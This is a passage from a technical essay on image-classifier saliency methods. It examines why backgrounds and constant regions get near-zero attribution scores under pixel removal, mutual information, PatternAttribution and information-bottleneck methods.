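Their proof for linear functions applies more directly to dark backgrounds. If Deletion sets pixels to zero, the best ranking follows each pixel's value times its weight, but if it adds random noise, the best ranking depends only on the weights. On the four-pixel image, setting the corner to 0 changes nothing, while adding noise between 0 and 1 raises the class score by 1.5 on average. A map that gives the corner a score of zero can therefore look faultless or badly wrong, depending on how the test replaces pixels.

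As a remedy, Picard and colleagues build a separate replacement for each network. They adjust an image until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are as close to zero as possible. The resulting patterns differ greatly between networks, and Picard and colleagues report that they achieve a better trade-off than the other replacements. However, the optimisation covers the whole image, so it doesn't guarantee that a piece of the pattern remains neutral beside a real dog.

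### Patches that add a signal

A black patch on a bright background removes what was there and adds a black shape with sharp edges, and either change may affect the model's output. Jain and colleagues call the distortion that such patches cause "missingness bias".

Jain and colleagues blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and ran ResNet-50, another convolutional network, on the results. With a random half of each image removed, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. For one photograph of a flatworm, the network predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling" depending on which squares were missing. With only a quarter of the image removed, the predictions already had little to do with the original subject, measured by the distance between class names in WordNet, a database of word meanings.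 The predictions also flipped quickly when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first, so the loss of useful content can't be the main cause.

The comparison model was ViT-S, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a set of tokens, each labelled with its position. An experimenter can therefore remove a patch by leaving out its token, without painting over anything. With half of the tokens missing, ViT-S still spread its predictions almost evenly over the classes, and when a prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one.

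Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different baseline colours and compared the top-scoring patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, these patches overlapped barely more than they would in random maps. They also removed the patches that scored highest in each of four maps, one of them random, and ResNet-50's predictions flipped at about the same rate for all four. On such a network, a background patch could get a score because removing it completes a crossword pattern.

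Balasubramanian and Feizi separated the effect of the patch's colour from that of its shape. They covered each object exactly with a black or grey mask, then cut the same mask into four pieces and moved the pieces to opposite corners. Comparing the two accuracies shows how much the mask's outline helps the network classify the covered object. For classes such as sunglasses and obelisks, covering the object with black or grey reduced accuracy surprisingly little. A black patch in the shape of sunglasses still looks much like sunglasses, and obelisks are generally grey anyway. Here the equal-replacement problem affects the object instead of the background.

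The colour could also push the prediction towards another class. Under a black mask, the network often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse, and it classified a bee eater as a kite or a vulture. A black patch can therefore make a region look less important than it is if the two are similar in colour, or more important if the patch resembles something else.

### Corrections and what they do to a flat region

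Retraining was the early remedy. When Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random, its predictions became much more stable when patches were removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi object that the retrained network is only a substitute for the one being explained. Retraining also doesn't help with black backgrounds, because blacking out a region that is already black leaves the input unchanged.

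The equality proof does not apply to dropping tokens, because the network then receives a smaller set of patches, and no colour could make that set equal to the full one. A patch of plain sky can therefore get a nonzero score. This score measures the effect of removing the patch rather than changing its colour.

Balasubramanian and Feizi looked for an equivalent for convolutional networks, which need a complete grid of values. Their method, layer masking, hides the region at every layer so that the network computes only with the visible part. Filters that overlap the edge of the hidden region still need values there, and zeros created false edges, so the method fills a strip just inside the region with averages of the neighbouring visible values.

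Layer masking greatly reduced the bias. When Balasubramanian and Feizi removed random 16-by-16 squares, ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over all fractions removed, was about 18% with black squares, 24% with grey ones and 58% with layer masking. Black squares at random positions did more harm than removing the most important squares first, which gave an average of 34%. They explain that the important squares lie together, while scattered ones look like a maze.

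On a flat region, however, the neighbours' average is the region's own colour. If someone removes a small square from the middle of an even sky, the method fills the strip just inside the hole's edge with the sky's values. The filters at the edge then compute what they computed before, and the hole shrinks from layer to layer until it closes. The output should barely change, because the fill meant to make the hole inconspicuous has restored the original.

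*Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) introduces ConvAD, a tool that hides part of an image without filling it in. ConvAD sets the activations that belong to the hidden region to zero at checkpoints throughout a convolutional network, without retraining it. The paper uses ConvAD to find small sets of pixels that preserve the original prediction when everything else is hidden. For a photograph of an ibex, ConvAD selected the head and horns. With four ordinary fill values (the minimum, zero, the average and the maximum), the selected pixels were small areas of background with almost no ibex in them.

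Chanchal and colleagues tested such selections by pasting them onto 100 plain colours and 100 photographs of other classes and counting how often the network still gave the original class. They used three networks and 150 images from each of four datasets. The ConvAD selections were usually the most robust, improving on those from painted masks by up to 62.5%. This is good evidence that the usual fill colours can make background pixels look sufficient when they aren't.

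The test is less informative about a background that scores zero. ConvAD sets activations to zero, and in the middle of a flat region many are probably zero already, such as those of neurons that respond only to edges. Setting these to zero changes nothing, just as painting a black region black changes nothing. Other neurons may be active on an even colour, and deactivating them does change the network's activations. Filters that overlap the edge of the hidden region also cause leaks, as Chanchal and colleagues acknowledge, because their outputs mix visible and hidden pixels.

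A more recent correction changes neither the image nor the network. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) start from a vision transformer that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan. When they black out parts of the scan that don't contain the tumour, the prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. They measure this bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked and complete images, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the frequencies match. If the network classified half of the complete scans and 90% of the masked ones as healthy, the divergence would be about 0.37.

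Their method, MCal, multiplies the network's logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each. It learns these numbers from pairs of complete and masked images, so that the corrected prediction for the masked image matches the original prediction for the complete one. They recommend a separate correction for each fraction of the image removed. In their medical datasets, MCal often reduced the divergence more than retraining did, and they conclude that the bias is often superficial. However, the divergence compares only how often each class is predicted. If masking changed ten predictions from tumour to healthy and ten from healthy to tumour, the measured bias would be zero.

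Some of the brain scans already contained black patches, and Sridhar and colleagues chose patches to black out regardless of their original values. Blacking out an already black patch does not change the logits, so its score is exactly zero when all images share a single correction. With separate corrections, the program counts the patch as removed and may apply a different matrix to the same logits, so the patch could receive a nonzero score even though the image has not changed.

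## Does a constant region carry no information about the output?

A defender of the near-zero scores could reply that constant regions deserve them. If the corner is dark in every image, nobody can learn anything about the digit by looking there, so a saliency map has no reason to highlight it. For a dataset-constant pixel, the argument runs as follows:

1. The pixel has the same value in every image, so its entropy is zero.
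2. A variable with zero entropy shares no information with any other variable, so the pixel's mutual information with the label and with the network's output is zero.
3. A pixel that carries no information about the output is unnecessary for it.
4. The pixel should therefore get a saliency score of zero.

The first two steps are mathematically correct for pixels that are constant across the dataset. Inferring necessity from information is harder to defend, and for flat regions even the first step can be false.

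### Entropy and mutual information in the four-pixel image

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a variable before seeing its value. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, define it as

H(X) = −Σ P(X = x) log P(X = x),

where the sum runs over all values that X can take. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Mutual information measures how much of the uncertainty about one variable disappears when someone learns another:

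I(X; C) = H(C) − H(C|X),

where H(C|X) is the average uncertainty that remains about C once X is known. Both quantities describe a whole set of images, so a single image has neither.

In the four-pixel example, half of the images are fours and half are nines, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit. The gap, x3, is dark in half of the images and bright in the other half, so its entropy is also 1 bit. Knowing the gap's value leaves no uncertainty about the label, so their mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The corner, x4, is dark with probability 1, and since log 1 = 0, its entropy is 0 bits. Knowing the corner's value leaves the label's entropy at 1 bit, so their mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Both mutual information values are the same for the network's output as for the label, because every four scores 3 and every nine scores 1.

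Rong and colleagues use mutual information as a proxy for the best accuracy any classifier could reach, because it bounds that accuracy from above and below. With two equally common classes, 1 bit allows 100% accuracy and 0 bits allow only 50%, so a classifier given only the corner could do no better than chance.

But these calculations don't use the network's weights, so we can't conclude from the corner's 0 bits that this network ignores the corner. The strokes, x1 and x2, also carry 0 bits because they are bright in both digits.

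The result also depends on which images are in the dataset. If one scan in 100 has a bright speck in the corner, regardless of the digit, the corner's entropy rises to about 0.08 bits. Its mutual information with the label is still zero, but its mutual information with the output is 0.08 bits, because the scores 6 and 4 occur only when there is a speck. A nine with a speck scores 4, more than a four without one. If the corner's weight were 0, the speck would carry no information about the output. Mutual information can therefore distinguish the two networks, but only if the corner varies across the dataset.

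### A flat background that gives the class away

Suppose every photograph of class A has a white background and every photograph of class B a black one, with equally many of each. Each background is constant within its image, but across the dataset each background pixel has an entropy of 1 bit and carries 1 bit about the class, so a classifier could reach 100% accuracy without using the object. Tan (2022) makes a similar point about baselines in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*: an all-black image seems uninformative to people, but it is informative to a classifier that separates black images from white ones.

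After the colour of one background pixel is known, the others add no information, so a background of 500 pixels still carries only 1 bit. Scoring each pixel by its own information would give a total of 500 bits for a label that contains only one, while scoring each by what it adds to the other 499 would give every background pixel a score of zero.

Saliency scores have the same problem. For example, a network might output 1 if most of an image's 500 background pixels are white and 0 otherwise. If the background is all white, blackening any single pixel leaves at least 499 white, so the output doesn't change and every pixel gets a removal score of zero. But blackening the whole background changes the output from 1 to 0.

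Shapley values, with both kinds of photograph as references, give each background pixel a score of 0.001. The scores have to add up to 0.5, the difference between this image's output and the average output, and all 500 background pixels get the same score. In a network that also used the object, an object pixel with a score of 0.1 would look a hundred times as important as a background pixel, but the whole background would have the same total score as five such object pixels.

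A different network could read just one of the 500 pixels and still give the same outputs on every photograph. All 500 would have the same mutual information with its output, so mutual information can't identify which pixels a network reads.

Measuring the information in each part of an image separately can miss the background's contribution entirely. Suppose each image shows a light or dark object on a light or dark background, with all four combinations equally common, and the class is "match" if the two have the same shade. The background and the object each carry 0 bits about the class on their own, but together they carry 1 bit. For this reason, Martin and Haufe (2026) object in *cc-Shapley* to measures that consider one feature at a time. A pixel that is constant across the dataset can't contribute information in this way, because its value is the same whatever the other pixels are.

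A patch whose colour never changes can still carry information through its position. Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. If the object is covered with a fixed colour, the position of the covered area still reveals the answer. They also trained classifiers on only the outlines of areas removed from small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, and found that the outlines contained a significant amount of information about the class.

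Tan proposes using as the baseline the input for which the network's class probabilities are most even. This input maximises the entropy of the network's prediction, which is different from the entropy of a pixel across images. If a network used the average background brightness as its probability of class A, a mid-grey baseline would make the probabilities even. Integrated gradients would then give each white background pixel 0.001 and each black one −0.001, so neither colour would score zero. Tan tested the idea on small artificial tables where the relevant columns were known, and the baselines that gave the most accurate scores were close to those with the most even predictions. The correct scores for MNIST are unknown, so Tan compared those maps with a combination of other methods' maps.

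### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

PatternNet and PatternAttribution use the dataset to find which parts of an image vary with the output. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) divide an input into a signal, which varies with the output, and a distractor, which contains no information about it. They developed the two methods because a network's weights may reflect the distractor more than the signal.

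For example, take a photograph with one pixel on an object and one on the wall behind it. The network has to tell whether the object is dark (0) or bright (1). A lamp is on in half of the photographs, regardless of the object, and adds 1 to both pixels. The network can cancel the lamp by subtracting:

f = object pixel − wall pixel.

The object's weight is 1 and the wall's is −1, as in the example of Kindermans and colleagues, which has random noise in place of the lamp. The two weights are equal in size, although the wall carries no information about whether the object is dark or bright. If the lamp lit the wall only half as strongly, the wall's weight would have to be −2, twice the size of the object's.

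For a linear model, the signal direction for pixel i is

a_i = cov(x_i, f) / var(f).

The covariance, cov, is positive if the pixel tends to be brighter when the output is higher, negative if it tends to be darker, and zero if there is no linear relation. The variance, var, measures how much the output varies. PatternNet uses the directions a_i themselves, while PatternAttribution multiplies them by the weights:

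score_i = w_i × a_i.

In the lamp example, the directions are (1, 0) and the scores are (1, 0), so the wall's score is zero. In the four-pixel example, the gap's covariance with the output is −0.5 and the output's variance is 1, so the gap's score is −2 × (−0.5) = 1. The constant pixels score zero. For a linear model the scores always add up to 1, so they can be read as shares of the output's variation.

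Kindermans and colleagues treat a network's additive constants in the same way. They regard each constant as a neuron whose value never changes, and set its contribution to zero because it doesn't vary with the output. A pixel that has the same value in every image of a dataset is equivalent to such a constant on those images. For example, a corner pixel that always had the value 1 and a weight of 3 would add 3 to every score.

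The zero is less secure in deep networks. For neurons followed by a ReLU, Kindermans and colleagues use only the images that make the neuron's sum y positive. The numerator of the signal direction becomes

E₊[x_i·y] − E₊[x_i]·E[y],

where E₊ is the average over those images and E the average over all images. For a pixel that always has the value c, this equals c × (E₊[y] − E[y]). Suppose y is 2 for half of the images and −1 for the rest. Its overall average is 0.5, so a constant pixel stored as 0 gets 0, but one stored as 1 gets 1.5. A dark corner's zero can therefore depend on the encoding again.

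This version did well when Kindermans and colleagues tested it on ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, a convolutional network. They replaced patches of 9 by 9 pixels with each patch's average colour, starting with the highest-scoring patches, and the network's confidence fell fastest when this version ranked them. But averaging doesn't change a patch of uniform sky, so they couldn't tell from this test whether the sky had the right score.

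Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, found another source of unwanted zeros. PatternAttribution uses the network's slope at the image, so like gradient × input it gives zero where the output has levelled off. They combined it with integrated gradients, which for a linear model means multiplying each pixel's signal direction, a_i, by its integrated gradients score. The combination beat nine other methods in a similar patch test. On the four-pixel image with a black baseline, however, the integrated gradients scores are (1, 1, 0, 0) and the signal directions are (0, 0, −0.5, 0), so the combination gives every pixel zero.

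### Should a score require a relation to the label?

Statisticians call a feature like the wall a suppressor variable. It has no relation to the label, but it improves predictions by helping to cancel noise in another feature. The object pixel alone carries 0.5 bits about the object and allows 75% accuracy. The wall alone carries 0 bits, but the two together carry 1 bit and allow 100% accuracy.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) mentions lighting and weather as possible suppressors in photographs, so an evenly lit background could well be one. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with watermarked photographs of cats and dogs, adds that a watermark across an object could also be a suppressor.

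Different methods give the wall different scores. The table shows their scores for a photograph of a dark object taken with the lamp on. Both pixels have the value 1, and the output is 0.

| Method | Object pixel | Wall pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 1 | −1 |
| Interventional Shapley value | 0 | −0.5 |
| Observational Shapley value | −0.25 | −0.25 |
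| PatternAttribution | 1 | 0 |

Haufe and colleagues think a method should give a feature a nonzero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. They call this the statistical association property. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already proposed this association as a prerequisite for importance. Of the methods in the table, only PatternAttribution has the property here.

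This is a general pattern. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the scores of many methods for a linear classifier with two features and correlated noise. The gradient, LIME and both versions of the Shapley value based on average model outputs gave the suppressor a nonzero score. The methods that gave it zero all used statistics of the training data. Tests that remove pixels don't expose the problem, because removing a suppressor makes the classifier less accurate.

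Haufe and colleagues worry that a doctor may reject a good model because the map highlights healthy tissue, or that a scientist may mistake a suppressor for a cause of disease. Martin and Haufe give the example of a blood sugar test for diabetes taken after breakfast. In their simplified formula, a reading of 125 is typical both of a diabetic who ate nothing and of a healthy person who ate 100 grams of carbohydrates. For a given reading, a bigger breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely, and ordinary Shapley values give a high carbohydrate intake a negative score. A reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

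The argument for scoring what the function computes is that the network needs the wall to classify the object. An object pixel of 1 could mean a bright object with the lamp off or a dark object with the lamp on. The bright wall shows that the lamp was on, which is a good explanation of why the network's output was "dark". PatternAttribution omits this explanation by giving the wall a score of zero.

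Chen and colleagues argue that most applications of explainable AI need scores that are true to the model, and they tested this with real loan data. They let hypothetical applicants change up to ten features to the average value, in order of the features' scores. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more than following the observational one. In another test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking found more of those 40. Haufe and colleagues also accept that purposes differ, since a developer who wants to discard unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, including suppressors.

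An attribution can be true to the data without meeting the association requirement. According to *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), observational Shapley values for a perfect model show how the information in the data relates to the labels. They still give the wall −0.25, because the wall is informative when combined with the object pixel.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to change the background. Haufe and colleagues write that, in an example like this one, changing the suppressor would not affect the output. That is correct if someone switches the lamp off, because both pixels darken by 1 and their difference stays the same. But darkening only the wall pixel in an image editor raises the output from 0 to 1. Both wall values occur in the dataset, so the output depends on the wall pixel within the data, even though the two have zero mutual information. Step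 3 of the argument is therefore false for pixels that vary.

Now suppose the lamp is on in every photograph. The wall pixel is always 1, so replacing its contribution with a constant of −1 would not change any output on the dataset. Under the association requirement, its score must be zero, because a constant isn't associated with anything. Both kinds of Shapley value are also zero, as they are for any pixel that is constant across the dataset, so even the scores that Chen and colleagues call true to the model don't reflect the wall pixel's weight. The gradient is still −1, and darkening the wall in an editor still raises the output by 1, but the output now depends on the pixel only for images outside the dataset.

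*ExplainerPFN* (2026) calls the choice between model and data a "well-known tension". It introduces a method that estimates scores from the data and the model's predictions alone. Such a method can't detect the dark corner's weight, because that weight has no effect on the predictions.

The association requirement also applies only to features unrelated to the label, which must score zero. Features related to the label may score zero too. A method that gave every pixel zero would satisfy the requirement, and so does the black baseline's zero for the gap that separates fours from nines. A zero on a background therefore doesn't show that the background is unrelated to the class.

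A method designed to meet the requirement can produce such a zero on a flat background. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the pattern idea to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. It fits a simple linear model around one image, then measures how each feature varies with that model's output among similar training images. They use the output instead of the true label because they want to explain the model, not the task. In their tests, PatternLocal gave fewer false positives than its competitors. But if all the training images similar to a white-background photograph also have white backgrounds, the background doesn't vary among them, so its covariance with the output is zero, even if its colour indicates the class across the whole dataset.

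## Is a region that is not needed for the prediction also not used?

Covariances and entropies describe a dataset, so they can't show how much of one image a network needs. Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) tests this by adding noise inside the network until little more than the features needed for the right class gets through. It then scores each region by the information that remains. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method with a guarantee that regions scored close to zero "are not necessary for the network's decision". This is a stronger guarantee than the methods covered so far give for a background with a near-zero score. It doesn't show that the network ignores the background, though, because a network can use a region it doesn't need.

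### Adding noise to a feature map

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers. Each number, or feature, summarises a patch of the image. IBA works on the feature maps of one layer partway through the network. The program first runs the network on many images and records each feature's mean μ and standard deviation σ. For the image under study, it then replaces each feature R with

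Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is random noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the feature. The number λ lies between 0 and 1, and each feature has its own. At λ = 1 the feature passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 the next layer receives only noise. The network's weights stay the same throughout.

The program searches for the values of λ that minimise

classification loss + β × information.

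The classification loss is small when the network still gives the right class a high probability. The second term grows with the amount of information that gets through, and β sets its weight. In the main version of the method, the search takes ten steps and starts with every λ at about 0.993, so the network works almost as usual at first. Each step uses ten copies of the image with different noise. The program also blurs the values of λ, because otherwise a grid pattern appears on the map. Finally, it adds up the scores of all features at each position and stretches the result to the size of the image.

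In one photograph, the faces of some monkeys scored up to 3 bits per pixel, while a tree scored close to zero. Schulz and colleagues conclude that the tree is not needed to predict the correct class.

### The score in bits

Suppose the feature has the value r in this image. Then Z follows a normal distribution with mean λr + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ. Pure noise has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The feature's score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two distributions. For normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the divergence is

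ln(s₂/s₁) + [s₁² + (m₁ − m₂)²] / (2s₂²) − 1/2.

Here s₁/s₂ = 1 − λ and m₁ − m₂ = λ(r − μ), so

score = −ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²(r − μ)²/σ² − 1].

This result is in nats, and dividing it by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits. At λ = 0, the score is 0 + ½(1 + 0 − 1) = 0 for any r. At λ = 0.5, a feature at its mean scores 0.693 + ½(0.25 − 1) = 0.318 nats, or 0.46 bits. For a feature two standard deviations above its mean, the middle term adds ½ × 0.25 × 4 = 0.5 nats, bringing the score to 1.18 bits.

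| λ | Score if r = μ | Score if r = μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.01 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.46 bits | 1.18 bits |
| 0.9 | 2.61 bits | 4.94 bits |

The class score doesn't appear in this formula. It affects the result only through the search for λ, which keeps a feature if it helps the classification enough to outweigh the penalty for keeping it. The number of bits therefore measures how much of a feature the search kept, not how far the class score would fall without it.

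Averaged over images, the formula overestimates the mutual information between R and Z, because it compares Z with independent, normally distributed noise. The guarantee still holds, because if the estimate is zero, the true value is zero too.

### Features that never vary

If σ = 0, the feature and the noise both equal μ in every image. Then Z = λμ + (1 − λ)μ = μ for every λ, so the bottleneck can't change the feature. The formula contains 0/0, so it gives no score. The true mutual information is zero because the feature is constant.

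The code by Schulz and colleagues has settings for such cases. Its documentation, *IBA.pytorch*, lists a minimum standard deviation σ of 0.01 and counts a feature as active only if it differs from zero in more than 1% of the images. The program presumably raises smaller values of σ to 0.01 and leaves inactive features out of the map. A feature that always equals 3 would then receive noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. This noise hardly affects the classification unless later layers amplify it enormously, so the search can reduce the information it lets through by lowering λ towards 0. The feature's saliency score ends up near zero even if removing the 3 would ruin the network's prediction.

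This is the same blind spot that resampling has for dataset-constant pixels, such as the corner of the four-pixel image.

The method handles flat regions such as a blue sky better. The features over the sky differ from those over a forest in the same place, so they have a positive σ, and noise replaces the sky with something else. A dark corner may also get a nonzero score in practice, because a feature partway through the network covers a patch of the image that may include a stroke near the corner.

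### What the guarantee covers

If a region's features all have λ = 0, the later layers receive only noise from it. If the network still gives the right class, a correct prediction is possible without the region. This holds for all the zero-scored regions together, because the noise covers them all at once, which is an advantage over removing pixels one at a time. In the earlier example of a network that checks whether most of 500 background pixels are white, removing any one pixel gives a score of zero, but the network can't answer reliably if a bottleneck replaces the information from all 500 with noise.

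Schulz and colleagues write that information from a zero-scored area "might still be used when no noise is added". In a blog post on the method, *Why did my Neural Network do that?*, Elflein leaves out this qualification and writes that such features "do not have an influence" on the predictions. The guarantee doesn't support that claim because it applies to a network with noise added, which can behave quite differently from the original.

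ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of the test images correctly without the bottleneck and 98.4% with it, at a penalty weight of β = 10/k, where k is the number of features in the layer. So for at least 22.4% of the images, the network was wrong without the noise and right with it. This happens because the search uses the correct label and can add noise to features that count against it, which Schulz and colleagues call suppressing negative evidence.

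Suppose a network classifies a husky as a wolf because of the snow behind it. If someone fits the bottleneck to the label "husky", the search covers the snow with noise, the network predicts "husky", and the snow scores about zero, even though it caused the original prediction. Fitting the bottleneck to "wolf" would avoid this mistake, but regions that provide evidence against "wolf" could then be covered with noise and score about zero too.

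The guarantee also fails if the noisy network gets the class wrong. At β = 100/k, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 42.7%, and from about 1000/k the search discarded everything and produced a uniform map. A map full of zeros is then evidence of a high β, and users should check the noisy network's prediction before trusting it. Raising β from 1/k to 10/k cut the information per feature by about 60%, while accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.4%, so some regions must have moved closer to zero even though the network under study was the same.

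*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025), which applies bottlenecks to models that relate images to text, raises this as a general objection to the method, since different settings of β can result in entirely different explanations. *TIB* (2026) applies bottlenecks to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It learns a separate noise variance for each sample but still fixes β at 0.1 for all its experiments.

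Scores close to zero also need careful interpretation, because they can add up over a large background, as they do with Shapley values. A hundred positions with 0.01 bits each could together carry 1 bit.

Schulz and colleagues also tested whether the highest-scoring pixels fall inside a box that people had drawn around the object. On ResNet-50, 62.0% did, against 46.8% for the best competing method. This is a good result for locating objects, but it doesn't show that the zeros outside the box are right, because a faithful map of a network that relied on backgrounds would do badly on this test. Schulz and colleagues similarly note that a map that highlights the tracks instead of the locomotive may be correct.

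### Two cues for the same answer

The gap between need and use is easiest to see when an image contains two cues for the same class. Let

f = max(a, b),

where a is a background cue, such as open water, and b is an object cue, such as a hull. Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. In this image both are present, so f = 1. Removing the water gives max(0, 1) = 1, and removing the hull gives max(1, 0) = 1. Removing both gives 0, which costs 1.

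Removing one cue at a time therefore assigns zero to both, although the score comes entirely from them. The first cue added raises f from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so averaged over both orders, each cue has a Shapley value of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

Suppose a simplified version of the bottleneck either passes a cue whole or sets it to 0. The penalty is 1 for losing the prediction and 0.1 for each cue passed. The total penalty is then 0.2 for passing both cues, 0.1 for passing either one alone, and 1 for passing neither. Two solutions tie for the lowest penalty, one with a zero for the water and one with a zero for the hull.

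The answers become more useful beside those for two other functions. One reads only the hull, and the other, min(a, b), needs both cues.

| Function | Single removal (water, hull) | Shapley value (water, hull) | Cues that the bottleneck passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | either one |
| b | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | the hull |
| min(a, b) | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | both |

If the bottleneck passes only the hull, the network may ignore water, or it may answer "ship" from water alone. The map is the same for both networks, and the guarantee is true of both. They differ on a photograph of empty water, where the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. The water's zero score therefore can't be used to tell whether the classifier will mistake an empty harbour for a ship.

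Shapley values separate these two networks, but they give max and min the same scores, so they can't show whether the water is necessary. Single removal separates all three here, but a pair of zeros alone would not distinguish a network that used the cues from one that ignored both.

A real bottleneck can also add partial noise, and it may then share the score between the cues because this can take fewer bits. In the table of bits, passing two average features at λ = 0.5 takes 0.92 bits in total, while passing one at λ = 0.9 takes 2.61. Whether sharing is better depends on how much noise the classification tolerates. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that in photographs with several copies of an object, the method may discard some of the evidence for the class. They also report that the maps vary slightly from run to run.

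*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) defines a set of pixels as sufficient if the classification stays the same when a mask covers everything else. It defines a complete explanation as a smallest set that is both sufficient and necessary. In the ship example, the water alone and the hull alone are each sufficient, but only the two together make a complete explanation. The water can therefore have a score of zero in a sufficient explanation, but not in a complete one.

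### Classifiers that need only a few pixels

A region is unnecessary, for a given replacement, exactly when the rest of the image is sufficient for the prediction. The less of an image a network needs, the weaker the evidence that it ignores a background just because that background is unnecessary. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* that common classifiers need very little of an image.

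Carter and colleagues searched each image for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence above a threshold. The search starts from the complete image. At each step it masks the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least, replacing it with the average value over the dataset. When no pixels remain, it restores them in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold. This would take about 4 billion runs of the network for each large ImageNet photograph, so for those they used gradients to choose 100 pixels at a time.

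In an experiment on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, ResNet18 classified 95.2% of the complete images correctly, and 94.8% when only a selected 5% of the pixels were kept, about 51 out of 1,024. Its average confidence was slightly higher on the reduced images. With 5% of the pixels chosen at random, its accuracy was 10%, the chance level for ten classes. Four people who looked at the selected pixels classified 19.2% of the images correctly.

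On ImageNet, the classifier Inception v3 needed on average 9.1% of an image's pixels to reach at least 90% confidence. These pixels often lay along the borders. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, and for a panda they included bamboo. For a traffic light and a street sign, patches of sky that a person would call empty were enough for a confident answer.

Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation and argue that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. Their main evidence is that new networks trained only on the 5% remnants reached nearly full accuracy on the remnants of test images, even when the new network had a different architecture from the one that had selected the pixels.

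Part of that success may have another explanation. ResNet20 reached 92.5% accuracy when trained on complete images but 94.9% when trained on the pixels that ResNet18 had selected. ResNet18 fell from 95.2% to 92.5% when trained on ResNet20's selections. In both cases, the accuracy was close to that of the network that chose the pixels. That network had seen the whole image, and its selection was meant to preserve its prediction, so the selection probably conveys that prediction as well as the content of the pixels. Rong and colleagues found a similar leak in the outlines of removed areas.

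*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) replies more directly. It applies the search to four random ImageNet photographs and five random labels, including "gibbon", "shovel" and "Australian terrier". For every combination, the search found a subset of the photograph's pixels that the network assigned to the chosen label with over 90% confidence. If some pixels of any photograph can be enough to produce the label "shovel", a sufficient subset does not necessarily show which pixels the network used for its original decision. The paper compares the search to an adversarial attack, which alters an image to force a chosen answer.

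Four photographs are a small sample, but each success clearly shows that a region can be sufficient for a prediction without the network using it. The reply doesn't remove the worry about sky and borders. The network did confidently predict "traffic light" from sky pixels alone, although an image reduced to those pixels is very unusual. Training new networks on subsets selected for random labels would help determine how much of the accuracy comes from the selection.

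The subsets also depend on the network and on the search. Other networks trained on complete images classified only 26% to 29% of ResNet18's subsets correctly, even when they had the same architecture. For ResNet20, many of the selected pixels lay along the bottom border, which Carter and colleagues traced to the way the search broke ties between pixels. Other pixels might therefore have served equally well.

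The search shows little about the pixels outside a sufficient subset, which are the ones that correspond to a near-zero background. The full version of the search looks for a second subset among the pixels that the first left out, then a third, until the remaining pixels no longer reach the threshold. As in the max example, if an image has two such subsets that share no pixels, each is sufficient, so neither is necessary. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) trains a network to mask images before it classifies them. The masks identify features that suffice for the prediction but aren't meant to recover all those that contributed, and it is difficult to tell whether the excluded regions contribute.

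### Bottlenecks on the pixels

IBA scores features deep in the network and stretches the scores over the image, so its maps are blurry. Moving the bottleneck to an early layer would sharpen them, but the assumption that features are normally distributed is less accurate there. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a photograph of a broom. As the bottleneck moves towards the input, IBA overestimates the information more and more, the search adds too much noise, and the broom fades from the map.

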